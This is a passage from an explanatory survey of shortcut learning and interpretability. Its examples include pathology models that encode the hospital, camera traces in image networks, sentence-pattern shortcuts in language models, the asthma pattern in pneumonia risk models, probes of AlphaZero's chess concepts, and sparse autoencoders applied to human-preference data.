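| DINOv2-B | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.05 | 34.5% |

CONCH and Hibou-L recognise tumours equally well but have margins at opposite ends of the range, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have distinguished them. Even the best models had patches for which the centre dominated. DINOv2-B was the worst at recognising tumours, but its median margin was higher than those of 11 of the 20 specialised models. Training on pathology images had taught those models more about both the tumours and the centres.

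Grisi and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on data in which tissue type and centre were increasingly correlated, much as Zech and colleagues had done with pneumonia. Classifiers built on models with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.93 on pictures from the training centres and 0.64 to 0.85 on pictures from new ones. An embedding's margin, measured before a classifier is trained on it, is therefore a fairly good predictor of how much the classifier will use the centre when centre and tissue type are correlated in the training data.

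A model that strongly encodes a sample's origin isn't always worse at its task. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on grading patches from nine prostate biopsies, all from one centre, by how abnormal the tissue looked. Accuracy fell by 20 to 27 percentage points when the training and test patches came from different biopsies rather than the same one. A patch's biopsy was easiest to identify from the features of HistoEncoder, a model trained only on prostate tissue (90.3% accuracy, against 11.1% by chance). Yet HistoEncoder was also the most accurate at grading new biopsies, at 59.7%, while Virchow2 scored 47.2% even though its features contained less information about the biopsy. Nine biopsies is a very small sample, but the result fits the distinction between features that can be decoded from a model and features the model uses.

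The effect on a real diagnosis may also be smaller than these tests suggest. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports a study of soft-tissue tumours that deliberately varied the stain and the scanner. Several foundation models, including Virchow and the second version of UNI, performed well despite these changes, particularly when the training data included a few slides with different staining.

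### Traces of the camera

Ordinary photographs also carry traces of how they were made. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studies traces of the camera, its settings and the processing of the image file. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail to make a file smaller. People rarely notice moderate compression, but it changes the pixels in a regular way.

If some categories of picture tend to have a particular compression setting, the setting helps predict the label. The researchers measured this association in ImageNet with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1. It was only 0.047 in the standard version, which has 1,000 categories, and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000.

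To test the effect, the researchers randomly assigned one of 22 compression settings to each of the 1,000 categories. They then recompressed the training pictures, using the category's own setting for a chosen share of them and a random setting for the rest. When the share was zero, the compression setting was barely decodable from the trained network's embeddings. As the share rose, the setting became easier to decode, and so did features they had not manipulated, including the make of the camera.

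When the compression setting of the training pictures correlated strongly with the objects they showed, the network became less accurate on the original test pictures. Its accuracy rose when the researchers compressed the test pictures according to the same scheme. The network had therefore used the compression setting to recognise objects.

A nearest-neighbour test provides the evidence when there is no artificial correlation. The researchers gave a test picture and other pictures of the same kind of object one compression setting, and gave all remaining pictures another. Then they reversed this, so that the test picture shared its setting only with pictures of other kinds of object. If compression had no influence on the embedding, both arrangements would give the same accuracy. The accuracies differed for networks trained on either version of ImageNet, and the gap was wider for those trained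 on the larger version. Some of that extra gap may be due to small differences in how developers trained the two groups.

Camera settings are associated with subjects too. In LAION, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web, photographs with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues took three sets of 6.4 million pictures from this collection, in which the association between subject and camera settings was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. The type of camera interfered most with networks trained on the set with the strongest association, and these networks were also the worst at recognising objects. This experiment isolates invisible traces less cleanly than the JPEG experiment, because aperture, for example, also affects how blurred the background looks.

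For some tasks, the developer wants the model to use these traces. Certain image networks are good at telling AI-generated pictures from photographs partly because they are sensitive to such traces.

### Sentence patterns in language models

In text, the order of word types can be an unintended cue, like the hospital or the camera. "Where is Paris located?" has the pattern adverb, verb, name, verb. If most questions with that pattern are about geography, a language model can learn to answer with a country, whatever the words mean. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

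The researchers tested this with OLMo 2, a family of open models already trained on about three trillion tokens. They trained three sizes of model further on 21,606 sentences built from facts in Wikipedia, using a different sentence pattern for each kind of fact. Sentences linking a place to its country, for instance, used the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". Facts about the genre of a book or film had a different, equally vague wording. None of the wordings revealed the subject through its meaning, so only the pattern was correlated with the subject.

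The models then had to complete facts in sentences that differed from the training sentences in various ways. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Size of model (parameters) | Training wording | Reworded, same meaning | Same pattern, opposite meaning | Wording from another kind of fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 53% | 90% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 75% | 90% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 84% | 93% | 40% |

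The last column is the strongest evidence that the models used the pattern. There, the phrase linking a place to its country still made sense, but the model had seen it only with other kinds of fact, and accuracy dropped by 41 to 54 percentage points. Unfamiliar wording explains much of the drop for the smallest model, since ordinary rewording lowered its accuracy almost as much. It doesn't explain the drop for the largest model, which handled rewording well but still lost more than half its accuracy when the pattern belonged to another subject.

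Reversing the meaning hardly changed the answers, so Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning. This result is less convincing than the last column, because a sentence denying that Paris is linked to a country has no obvious correct completion, and the models never had to notice a negation during training. The pattern was also not enough by itself, since the models got only 13% to 24% right when the researchers replaced the words with random ones of the same types.

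The results for models without this special training are mixed. On a task of judging the mood of tweets, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2's score fell from 85% to 48% when the question used a pattern from another task. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the score of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell only from 84% to 81%. The researchers did not control what these models saw in training, and had to infer from their performance which patterns were familiar. The finding therefore shows that language models can learn to use sentence patterns in this way, but gives only a rough idea of how often they do.

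### Larger models and broader training data

Scale has helped make pathology models more robust, but not reliably. According to Ebbert and Della Corte, Kömen's group found a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness. Virchow2 trained on 3.1 million slides, about twice as many as Virchow, and scores better on both the original robustness index and the median margin. But Phikon-v2 trained on more than ten times as many patches as Phikon, and its robustness index is lower (0.74 against 0.84). Hibou-L, a larger version of Hibou-B, also has a lower median margin on Camelyon (−0.44 against −0.09).

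The other studies don't show a clear benefit from scale either. The larger version of ImageNet produced networks that were more sensitive to camera traces, and the largest OLMo 2 model depended on sentence patterns as much as the smallest did.

The correlations in the data probably matter more than the amount of data. In the LAION experiment, the three training sets were the same size, and the network that recognised objects best was the one trained on the set with the weakest association between subject and camera settings. Adding slides from many more centres should help a pathology model if each centre contributes a similar mix of diseases, but if each new centre specialises in one disease, the model can still use the centre as a clue to the disease. BIFOLD reports that the most robust models had trained on more diverse data, or on images together with written reports.

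Developers have also begun training models specifically to reduce this problem. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that additional training raised the revised robustness index of every pathology model tested by 0.048 to 0.366. Many of the models ended up near 0.9.

### How common are unintended correlations?

Nobody knows what share of trained models depend on an unintended correlation. Researchers tend to publish striking failures and rarely write papers about models that learned what their developers wanted. Even in the pneumonia study, two of the five comparisons between familiar and new hospitals showed no clear drop in performance.

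The pathology benchmarks are less selective, since they cover most of the widely used models. All the models they tested encode the medical centre. But the benchmarks only test for a correlation that the researchers had thought of in advance. Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that their margin requires a label for the suspected feature, so it can't detect a feature that nobody has recorded. Published cases may therefore exaggerate the problem in some respects and miss part of it in others.

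An unexpected correlation can also be a real discovery. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* mentions networks that predicted blood pressure, smoking and the risk of heart disease from photographs of the retina. Other networks predicted how much pain patients felt from X-rays of their knees, which helped account for previously unexplained differences in pain between racial groups. Researchers who dismissed every prediction that a doctor couldn't make would have rejected these findings along with the predictions about beans and beer.

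Testing at another hospital helps tell the two apart. Predictions of age and sex from heart ultrasounds passed that test, and doctors already knew that both affect the shape of the heart. The X-ray networks that predicted race also passed, but nobody has identified what they detect. Hill and colleagues conclude that claims to have found a new medical signal with a network should have to meet a higher standard of proof.

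## Are hand-written features more accurate or safer?

Most of the failures in hospitals involved learned features, but finding out whether hand-written ones would have done better requires testing both on similar problems. Learned features became more accurate for photographs, speech and text years ago. The comparison is less clear for tables of data, because each column is already a quantity that somebody chose to record.

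### Tables of data

TabArena is a benchmark that compares models on 51 tabular datasets. In *TabPrep*, Tschalzev, Erickson and colleagues (2026) complain that such benchmarks leave out feature engineering, although it often has a decisive effect in machine learning competitions. Their program, also called TabPrep, adds columns for three patterns that common models tend to miss.

| Pattern | Example | Columns that TabPrep adds |
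|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic between columns | Debt payments as a share of income | Ratios, products, differences and sums |
| An effect that depends on a category | A rent that is low for one city and high for another | The value compared with the average for its category |
| Numbers that act like categories | Shop 17 need not resemble shop 18 | The average label of training rows with the same combination of values |

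Suppose borrowers default when payments exceed 40% of their income. On a chart of payments against income, the boundary is a sloping line. A decision tree splits the data on one column at a time, so it can only approximate that line with a staircase of many splits. If the table has a column for the ratio of payments to income, the tree needs only one split. Neural networks can draw sloping boundaries, but in tests on data with known arithmetic patterns, they also did better with added columns of this kind. None of the models that Tschalzev and colleagues examined learned the kind of pattern in the rent example without help.

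TabPrep was combined with four models: a linear model, LightGBM (which uses decision trees), a neural network called TabM, and TabPFN-2.5, a tabular foundation model. A tabular foundation model has already been trained on many other tables. Given the labelled rows of a new table as context, it predicts the missing labels without further training.

On 24 of the 51 datasets, at least one of the four models with TabPrep's extra columns beat the best previous result. The count falls to 19 if the comparison includes TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2, two foundation models that were added to the benchmark after TabPrep was finished. Any four strong new entries would probably set a few records by luck, but TabPrep also raised the average rating of all four models. With the extra columns, TabPFN-2.5 was rated above both newer models.

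Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They tested 12 versions of TabPFN and TabICL, counting classifiers and regressors separately, on 13 of the TabArena datasets. They compared each model's score on the original data with its score after each of up to 26 kinds of feature engineering, including six variants of TabPrep. For each dataset, they recorded the gain from whichever kind worked best. The table shows the median of those gains.

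| Models | Measure | Oldest version | Newest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN classifiers (v1 and v3) | Points of macro-F1, a score that weights all categories equally | 1.21 | 0.25 |
| TabICL classifiers (v1 and v2) | Points of macro-F1 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| TabPFN regressors (v2 and v3) | Reduction in prediction error | 2.06% | 0.19% |

Even the small gains in the last column overstate the benefit, because Wu and colleagues picked the best method after seeing the test results. With 26 attempts, one will often come out slightly ahead by chance. The typical method didn't help any version, and the TabPrep variants lowered the score of the newest TabPFN classifier by a median of 1.47 points.

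On a dataset about the noise made by air flowing over a wing section, adding TabPrep's extra columns reduced the error of TabPFN-2.5 from 1.134 to 1.030. The newer TabPFN v3 had an error of 1.008 on the original table and 1.022 with TabPrep. It did better without the extra columns than the older model did with them, perhaps because it could already derive the same information from the original table.

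The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Wu and colleagues used small tables of 748 to 1,538 rows, because the first TabPFN can't train on more than 1,024 rows. The three nonlinear models in the TabPrep study gained most on tables with 10,000 to 100,000 training rows, where there is more evidence to tell a useful new column from a coincidence.

The two groups also used the new columns differently. Wu and colleagues ran every model at its default settings with whatever columns the method produced. Tschalzev and colleagues tried 200 configurations of each model and added columns to only a quarter of them, so tuning could discard the columns where they did harm. They say this tuning is needed to limit the risk of losing accuracy on some datasets.

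Wu and colleagues tested only foundation models, while some of TabPrep's records came from other kinds of model. TabPrep was also not compared with TabPFN v3. The number of records it held fell from 24 to 19 when two newer models were added to the comparison, which fits the trend Wu and colleagues found.

Neither study measured what an expert can add. Tschalzev and colleagues acknowledge that successful feature engineering usually depends on knowledge of the subject, which a benchmark can't supply for 51 datasets. Wu and colleagues accept that features based on such knowledge may still help if they contain information the model can't recover from the table.

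TabPrep's columns also lack much of the readability people associate with hand-written features. A person wrote the recipes, but the program applies them to whatever columns the data has and can pass up to 2,000 features to a model. A loan officer could dispute the ratio of debt to income, but probably wouldn't check 2,000 ratios and averages.

### Counting cells

A model that uses a short list of features people can check may be only slightly less accurate than one that uses learned features. In *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?*, Ndubuisi (2026) tried to predict the activity of four groups of genes from scans of tissue from 284 breast cancer patients. One model used 54 features based on counts of different kinds of cell. Another used embeddings from the pathology foundation model UNI2, with 1,536 numbers describing each patient's tissue. A third used only tissue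 composition, meaning how much of the slide was tumour, supporting tissue or dead tissue.

The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured activity in patients held out of training.

| Gene group | Tissue composition | 54 cell-count features | UNI2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oestrogen-related (ER/luminal) | 0.207 | 0.438 | 0.487 |
| Cell division | 0.229 | 0.427 | 0.513 |
| Basal (typical of one type of breast cancer) | 0.469 | 0.443 | 0.493 |
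| Immune activity | 0.082 | 0.518 | 0.561 |

UNI2 beat the cell counts on all four groups, by 0.043 to 0.085. With 284 patients, the random error in a single correlation of this size is about 0.05, but the error in the gaps is probably smaller because both models were tested on the same patients. For the basal genes, UNI2's lead over tissue composition was small enough to be due to chance.

The choice of foundation model matters as much as the choice between learned and hand-written features. In an earlier version of the analysis, the cell counts appeared to beat the learned features on immune activity, by 0.518 to 0.470. Ndubuisi had used a different foundation model, CONCH, after a preliminary comparison of only nine of the 11 candidates. UNI2 performed best when all 11 were compared. Choosing UNI2 on nearly the same patients used in the analysis may have favoured it slightly.

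A hospital that gives up 8% to 17% of the correlation gets a model that a pathologist can dispute. She can recount the immune cells on a slide, or object that the amount of dead tissue shouldn't affect a particular prediction. Engineers can scan one slide on two machines and see which counts change. They can also measure a change when the features are 1,536 unnamed numbers, but it's much harder to say what has changed. For a prediction that affects treatment, being able to make these checks seems worth the lost correlation.

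However, software detects and classifies the cells to produce these counts, so a reviewer has to check that step as well. Cell measurements can also be affected by the scanner. In a separate analysis, Ndubuisi found 14,610 significant correlations between such measurements and the main dimensions of a learned representation. More than half disappeared after an adjustment for image resolution, which implies that many of the cell measurements vary with resolution.

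### The tag on the horse photographs

The model that recognised horses by a source tag, a well-known example of a shortcut, used hand-written features (SIFT and Fisher vectors). About a fifth of the horse photographs in its training collection, VOC 2007, have such a tag, usually at the bottom left. Lapuschkin and colleagues found this shortcut by using a method that divides a classifier's score among the pixels of the picture.

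They then changed the pictures to test this. When they removed the tag, the model no longer recognised a horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the model labelled it "horse". They also tested a deep network for comparison. Its output was practically the same with and without the tag, and its score came mainly from the horse and rider.

The two models scored almost the same on the ordinary test, with average precision on horses of 80.5% and 81.6%. The test photographs had the same tags as the training photographs, so a model that recognised the tag was scored as if it had recognised the horse. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing this.

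Each step of the feature map had a sensible purpose, yet together they preserved the tag very well:

1. SIFT keeps edges because they show the outlines of objects, but printed letters consist of sharp edges too. After SIFT's rescaling, small grey letters can count as much as the outline of a horse.
2. The Fisher vector keeps whatever is unusual about an image's patches. Horses vary in pose, colour and distance from the camera, but the same lettering is unusual in nearly the same way every time.
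3. To keep rough position, the engineers computed separate Fisher vectors for the whole picture, three strips and four quarters. In the vector for the whole picture, the tag's patches are a tiny minority. In the lower left quarter they make up a larger share.
4. Training gave large weights to whichever entries best predicted the label. The collection was small and not very varied, so few pictures counted against the tag.

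Lapuschkin and colleagues blame the division into regions and the lack of variety in the data. Nobody wrote a feature for lettering, so a reviewer who suspected the tag would have had no such feature to delete. The tag's influence was spread across a list of about 330,000 numbers that also described horses, grass and fences. The practical remedy would have been to crop or paint over the tags in the training pictures, which works just as well for a network.

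The same Fisher vector model used other cues of this kind. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) found that it recognised boats mostly by the water below them, and sheep by their woolly texture and partly by the grass. The network relied on the boat itself and on the outline of the sheep. It scored only 6 percentage points higher than the Fisher vector model on boats, but 24 points higher on sheep. The Fisher vector model labelled a picture of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

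These results don't prove that learned features are safer, because the two models had different training data. The Fisher vector model trained only on VOC 2007. The network trained first on ImageNet, which includes categories for zebras and sorrel horses, and then on VOC 2012. Lapuschkin and colleagues think this earlier training gave the network features that responded to the animals rather than to the quirks of the VOC pictures. A network trained from scratch on VOC 2007 might also have used the tag.

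The network also had a shortcut of its own. It accepted only square pictures, so the developers had written preprocessing code that padded the others by repeating the pixels along their edges. Photographs of aeroplanes usually have plain blue sky at the edges, which produced smooth blue padding, and the network learned to use this padding to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding method strongly affected its answers. The researchers missed the shortcut when they looked through the results by hand, and found it only when they used a program to group pictures by which areas had contributed to the score.

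### Asthma and pneumonia

Readable features were more useful in a medical project from the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. On one set of records, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features.

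Another model trained on the same kind of data produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors told the researchers that the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than average. If hospitals had used the rule to decide whom to send home, they would have withheld the treatment that lowered these patients' risk.

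The team assumed that the network had learned the same thing. They knew how to correct it for asthma, but had no good way to find out what else might need correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive unusually intensive treatment and therefore appear to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could fix that by changing a single weight.

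Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a type of model that gives up less accuracy:

score = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve or chart for one feature or a pair of features. People chose the 46 features, and training determined the shape of each curve. On records of 14,199 patients, the model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) writes that this kind of model is as accurate as the best neural networks from the original project.

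The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a graph showing that asthma lowered the risk. An expert can delete that graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The model also gave lower risk scores to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too received earlier and more intensive treatment. The rules from the 1990s had not covered these conditions. If the old network had learned the same patterns, as Caruana believes, the team was right to worry about other hidden errors.

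Plotting the curves also showed that some columns didn't mean quite what their names suggested. One column held the results of a blood test for urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys remove. It contained a zero if staff had not done the test or had assumed the result was normal, and the model associated zero with low risk. Doctors probably skip the test for patients who look healthy, so the column partly records their judgment, which a reviewer would have had no reason to suspect from its name alone.

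Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on what the model is for. Caruana points out that an insurer could use the pattern to forecast deaths under current treatment more accurately. The pattern becomes dangerous when a hospital uses the prediction to decide who gets that treatment.

Removing the asthma column before training would not solve the problem, he warns, and one reason is that related columns can take its place. In an invented linear model, suppose asthma changes the risk score by −0.4 and wheezing changes it by +0.1. Of the patients who wheeze, 60% have asthma, compared with 10% of the others. If the developer removes the asthma column and retrains the model, the weight for wheezing becomes

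0.1 − 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.1) = −0.1

Now wheezing seems to protect patients. If she keeps the column during training and deletes its term afterwards, the weight for wheezing stays at +0.1. Caruana therefore recommends keeping such columns in the data, training a readable model and then editing it.

The edit still depends on knowledge from outside the data. Few of the asthma patients in the records went without intensive treatment, so the data can't show how high to redraw the curve. The corrected model would even score worse on an ordinary test set, because the asthma patients in it received the same treatment.

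### Choosing an optimisation algorithm

A model can learn a shortcut even from a few features defined by exact formulas. Optimisation algorithms search for the input that gives a function its lowest value, and different algorithms suit different functions. Engineers therefore train models to predict which algorithm will do best on a given function. These models usually use landscape features, which are hand-written formulas that describe a function's shape from a sample of its values.

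In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) studied two algorithms that use only the order of the values. Suppose three points have the values 1, 2 and 9. Squaring them gives 1, 4 and 81, in the same order, so both algorithms behave exactly as before. The features can still change. Engineers normally rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, which puts the middle point at 1/8 = 0.125 before squaring and at 3/80 = 0.0375 afterwards.

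The researchers trained models on ordinary functions and tested them on versions with the values stretched unevenly but kept in the same order. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

| Features | Ordinary functions | Stretched functions |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 landscape features | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Only the 36 that stretching cannot change | 0.45 | 0.45 |
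| Landscape features computed from ranks | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Features from values and from ranks together | about 0.85 | at most 0.25 |

The model with all 59 features could use the 36 reliable ones, but it relied heavily on the other 23. Adding rank-based features to the original list didn't help much either, because the model kept using the information that the stretching changes. The engineers' usual rescaling had removed one kind of irrelevant information but left another.

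The old features probably did so well on ordinary functions because the test set contained new versions of the 24 functions in the training set. A feature that helps identify the function then also helps predict which algorithm will perform better, even if neither algorithm uses the information in it.

Because every feature had a formula, Tanaka and colleagues could identify those that depended only on the order of the values and delete the rest. They could also replace the values with ranks before computing the features. Either change guarantees that stretching has no effect. Adding stretched examples to the training data was less reliable. It raised the original features' score on stretched functions to 0.58, below the 0.66 that the rank-based features achieved without them.

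The evidence for the shortcut comes from one pair of algorithms on functions with ten inputs. When the researchers allowed for the particular choice of functions, the comparison between all 59 features and the 36 reliable ones was inconclusive. On kinds of function missing from the training data, every version of the model, even with only the reliable features, typically did worse than predicting the average.

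### Finding and deleting a bad feature

The hand-written features in these examples did not prevent unintended correlations. Formulas meant to describe outlines also captured a photograph's source tag, and a column of blood test results reflected doctors' decisions about whom to test.

How easily someone could remove the correlation depended on how the features were organised. Asthma had its own term among the 56 in the pneumonia model, so an expert could change it without changing the others. With the 59 landscape features, someone could tell from the formulas which ones to drop. People also wrote the formulas behind the Fisher vector, but the vector had no separate entry for the tag.

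Hand-written features are safer mainly when the list is short enough to read, each entry has a clear meaning, and someone with the right knowledge reads it. Chest pain was a named column in the pneumonia records from the beginning, but the team didn't discover what a model could learn from it until they plotted its curve about 20 years later.

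## Can the features a model chose be read back?

The pneumonia team could correct the asthma pattern because asthma had a name and its own term in the formula. A trained network has thousands of units without such labels. Researchers have several ways to recover part of a feature list from it after training, which differ in what a person must know beforehand and in what the result proves.

### Heatmaps

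A heatmap divides a model's score among the parts of its input, such as the pixels of a photograph. This works well when an unintended feature sits apart from the object, like the tag on the horse photographs, but helps much less when both occupy the same pixels. If a heatmap highlights a cow's flank, the network may be using the animal's outline, the pattern of its coat or the colour brown. Because a heatmap shows only where the evidence was, it could not have settled the dispute about texture and shape.

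A plausible heatmap may also reflect little of what the network has learned. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) mentions an experiment in which explanations of this kind looked the same for a trained network as for an untrained one.

### Stockfish's features in AlphaZero

A linear probe tests a network's activity for a concept that someone has already named and can compute. McGrath and colleagues took an unusually good list of concepts to test for in AlphaZero from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8, whose sub-functions include material, mobility, king safety and threats. Later versions of Stockfish replaced this evaluation with a network. The researchers added 116 functions of their own for details such as forks and pins. AlphaZero had learned only by playing against itself, so it could not have picked up these concepts by imitating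 people.

The researchers drew 100,000 games at random from an archive of human games. For the positions in them, they computed every concept and recorded the network's activity after each of its 20 blocks of layers, 16,384 numbers at a time. A probe then had to predict the concept c from the activity z:

c ≈ w · z + b

The researchers fitted w and b to minimise the squared error plus λ · Σ|wᵢ|, a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero. Without such a restriction, a probe with 16,384 inputs might compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the network. For most concepts, they trained the probe on about 100,000 positions. They repeated this for every block and at many points during AlphaZero's million training steps, which showed when and where each concept became decodable.

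They also ran the probes on the raw board and on an untrained network, which matters because some concepts are easy to decode without training. For example, a probe can decode the number of pieces each player has from the board itself, so finding that number inside the trained network doesn't show that the network learned to compute it.

| Concept | What the probes found |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | R² above 0.75 by block 10, from 64,000 training steps onwards |
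| Whether the opponent threatens mate in one move | Accuracy rises all the way through the network |
| Threats, material, and imbalance (a score for combinations of pieces) | Accuracy peaks in an early block and then drops sharply |
| Number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop | Low accuracy everywhere |

Many of the concepts could barely be decoded early in training and began to appear at around 32,000 steps. The network also started to favour standard opening moves around then. A second training run gave similar results for the concepts, although separate runs could settle on different openings. In one famous position, two of four runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave it less than 8%.

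Most of the concepts that the probes could not find concerned pawns. AlphaZero may lack these concepts, or the probes may have missed them, since a board usually has more pawns than other pieces and the penalty limits how many units a probe can use. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing.

McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In 12 of them the estimate was far too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen, usually in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's search follows an exchange to its end, so its evaluation function can ignore what happens next. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through one, so its network has to look ahead a little. The probe had found a feature close, but not identical, to Stockfish's score.

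These results do not establish that AlphaZero uses the concepts. In the journal version of the study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tried to use six of Stockfish's functions to predict the network's forecast of a game's result. Material and space had weights clearly different from zero after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps and became important from about 32,000. The weight for imbalance stayed close to zero, although probes could decode imbalance from the early blocks.

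A large weight in this calculation shows only a correlation. An intervention would be better evidence, but is hard to design in chess. Suppose a queen is pinned, so that moving it would expose its own king to check. An experimenter who wants to change only the feature "the queen can be captured" has to move the queen, which also puts the king in check. Changing the network's activity directly avoids this problem, but may create a state that no real position would produce.

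The probes also explain the early blocks better than the late ones. The researchers broke the activity of the later blocks into recurring patterns but could not explain most of those patterns. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a different kind of chess network. That network's early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, while its deeper layers managed only 50% to 65%.

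### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A probe can only find a concept that someone has already thought of. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, used AlphaZero's choices to look for concepts that nobody had thought of. For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. The researchers looked for a direction in the network's activity that was stronger at each step of the preferred line than at the same step of the inferior lines. Among the directions that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute entries, to keep it simple.

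This produced a great many directions, and most were useless or already familiar. The researchers filtered them in two steps:

1. They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of the best moves for a concept. They trained it on example positions for that concept and checked whether it improved on new ones, compared with training on random positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
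2. They tested whether each remaining direction was easier to build from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1%, which left less than 2% of the original list.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

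| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the four grandmasters went from 25% to 47%. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because four people is a very small sample. They also acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. A second group who studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped to rule that out, and the study did make that kind of comparison for the early version of AlphaZero.

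One of the puzzles shows why these concepts are hard to name. A grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it somewhere else, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. Schut and colleagues could describe the concept only loosely, as using small tactical threats for long-term aims, and they admitted that what its examples have in common is not obvious. People can apparently learn a feature from examples before anyone can put it into words, but a reviewer can't object to it until someone does.

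### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that proposes a list of features without any concepts supplied in advance. It takes the activity x of some layer and turns it into a longer list z, which may have many times as many entries. It then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz

Each column of D is a direction in the layer's activity, and each entry of z is how strongly one such direction is present. Training minimises

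‖x − x̂‖² + α · Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity in z, which pushes most entries of z to zero for any one input. Developers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by shrinking z and lengthening the directions.

In a layer with two units, one that responds to cows and one to grass, a cow on grass gives x = (1, 1). The autoencoder could rebuild this from two directions, (1, 0) for "cow" and (0, 1) for "grass", each with strength 1. With α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.20. The autoencoder could also use a single diagonal direction, (0.71, 0.71), with strength 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good, and the penalty is only 0.14.

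If most cows in the data stand on grass, the autoencoder's loss can favor adding a feature for "cow on grass". This feature describes the network's activity compactly, but it merges the cow and the grass, which the developer most wanted to tell apart. The loss also doesn't include the network's answer, so a feature on the list may have no effect on that answer.

Many recent autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the K largest entries of z. Both methods produce a list of numbered features without names. To interpret each feature, researchers have to look at the inputs that activate it most strongly and guess what they have in common, and they now usually use a language model to do this.

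### What human feedback rewards

Sparse autoencoders have been particularly useful on data about human preferences. Chatbot developers show people two answers to the same request and record which they prefer. They use these choices to train a reward model to score answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Any feature that predicts people's choices can therefore affect how the chatbot answers everyone.

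In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues looked for such features in seven collections of choices. They computed an embedding of each answer in a pair, subtracted one from the other, and trained a small autoencoder with 32 features on the differences. About four features were active for a typical pair. A language model described each feature from five examples. A second model used the description to judge 300 other pairs, and the researchers dropped any description that did not match the feature's activity. Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

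| Collection | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

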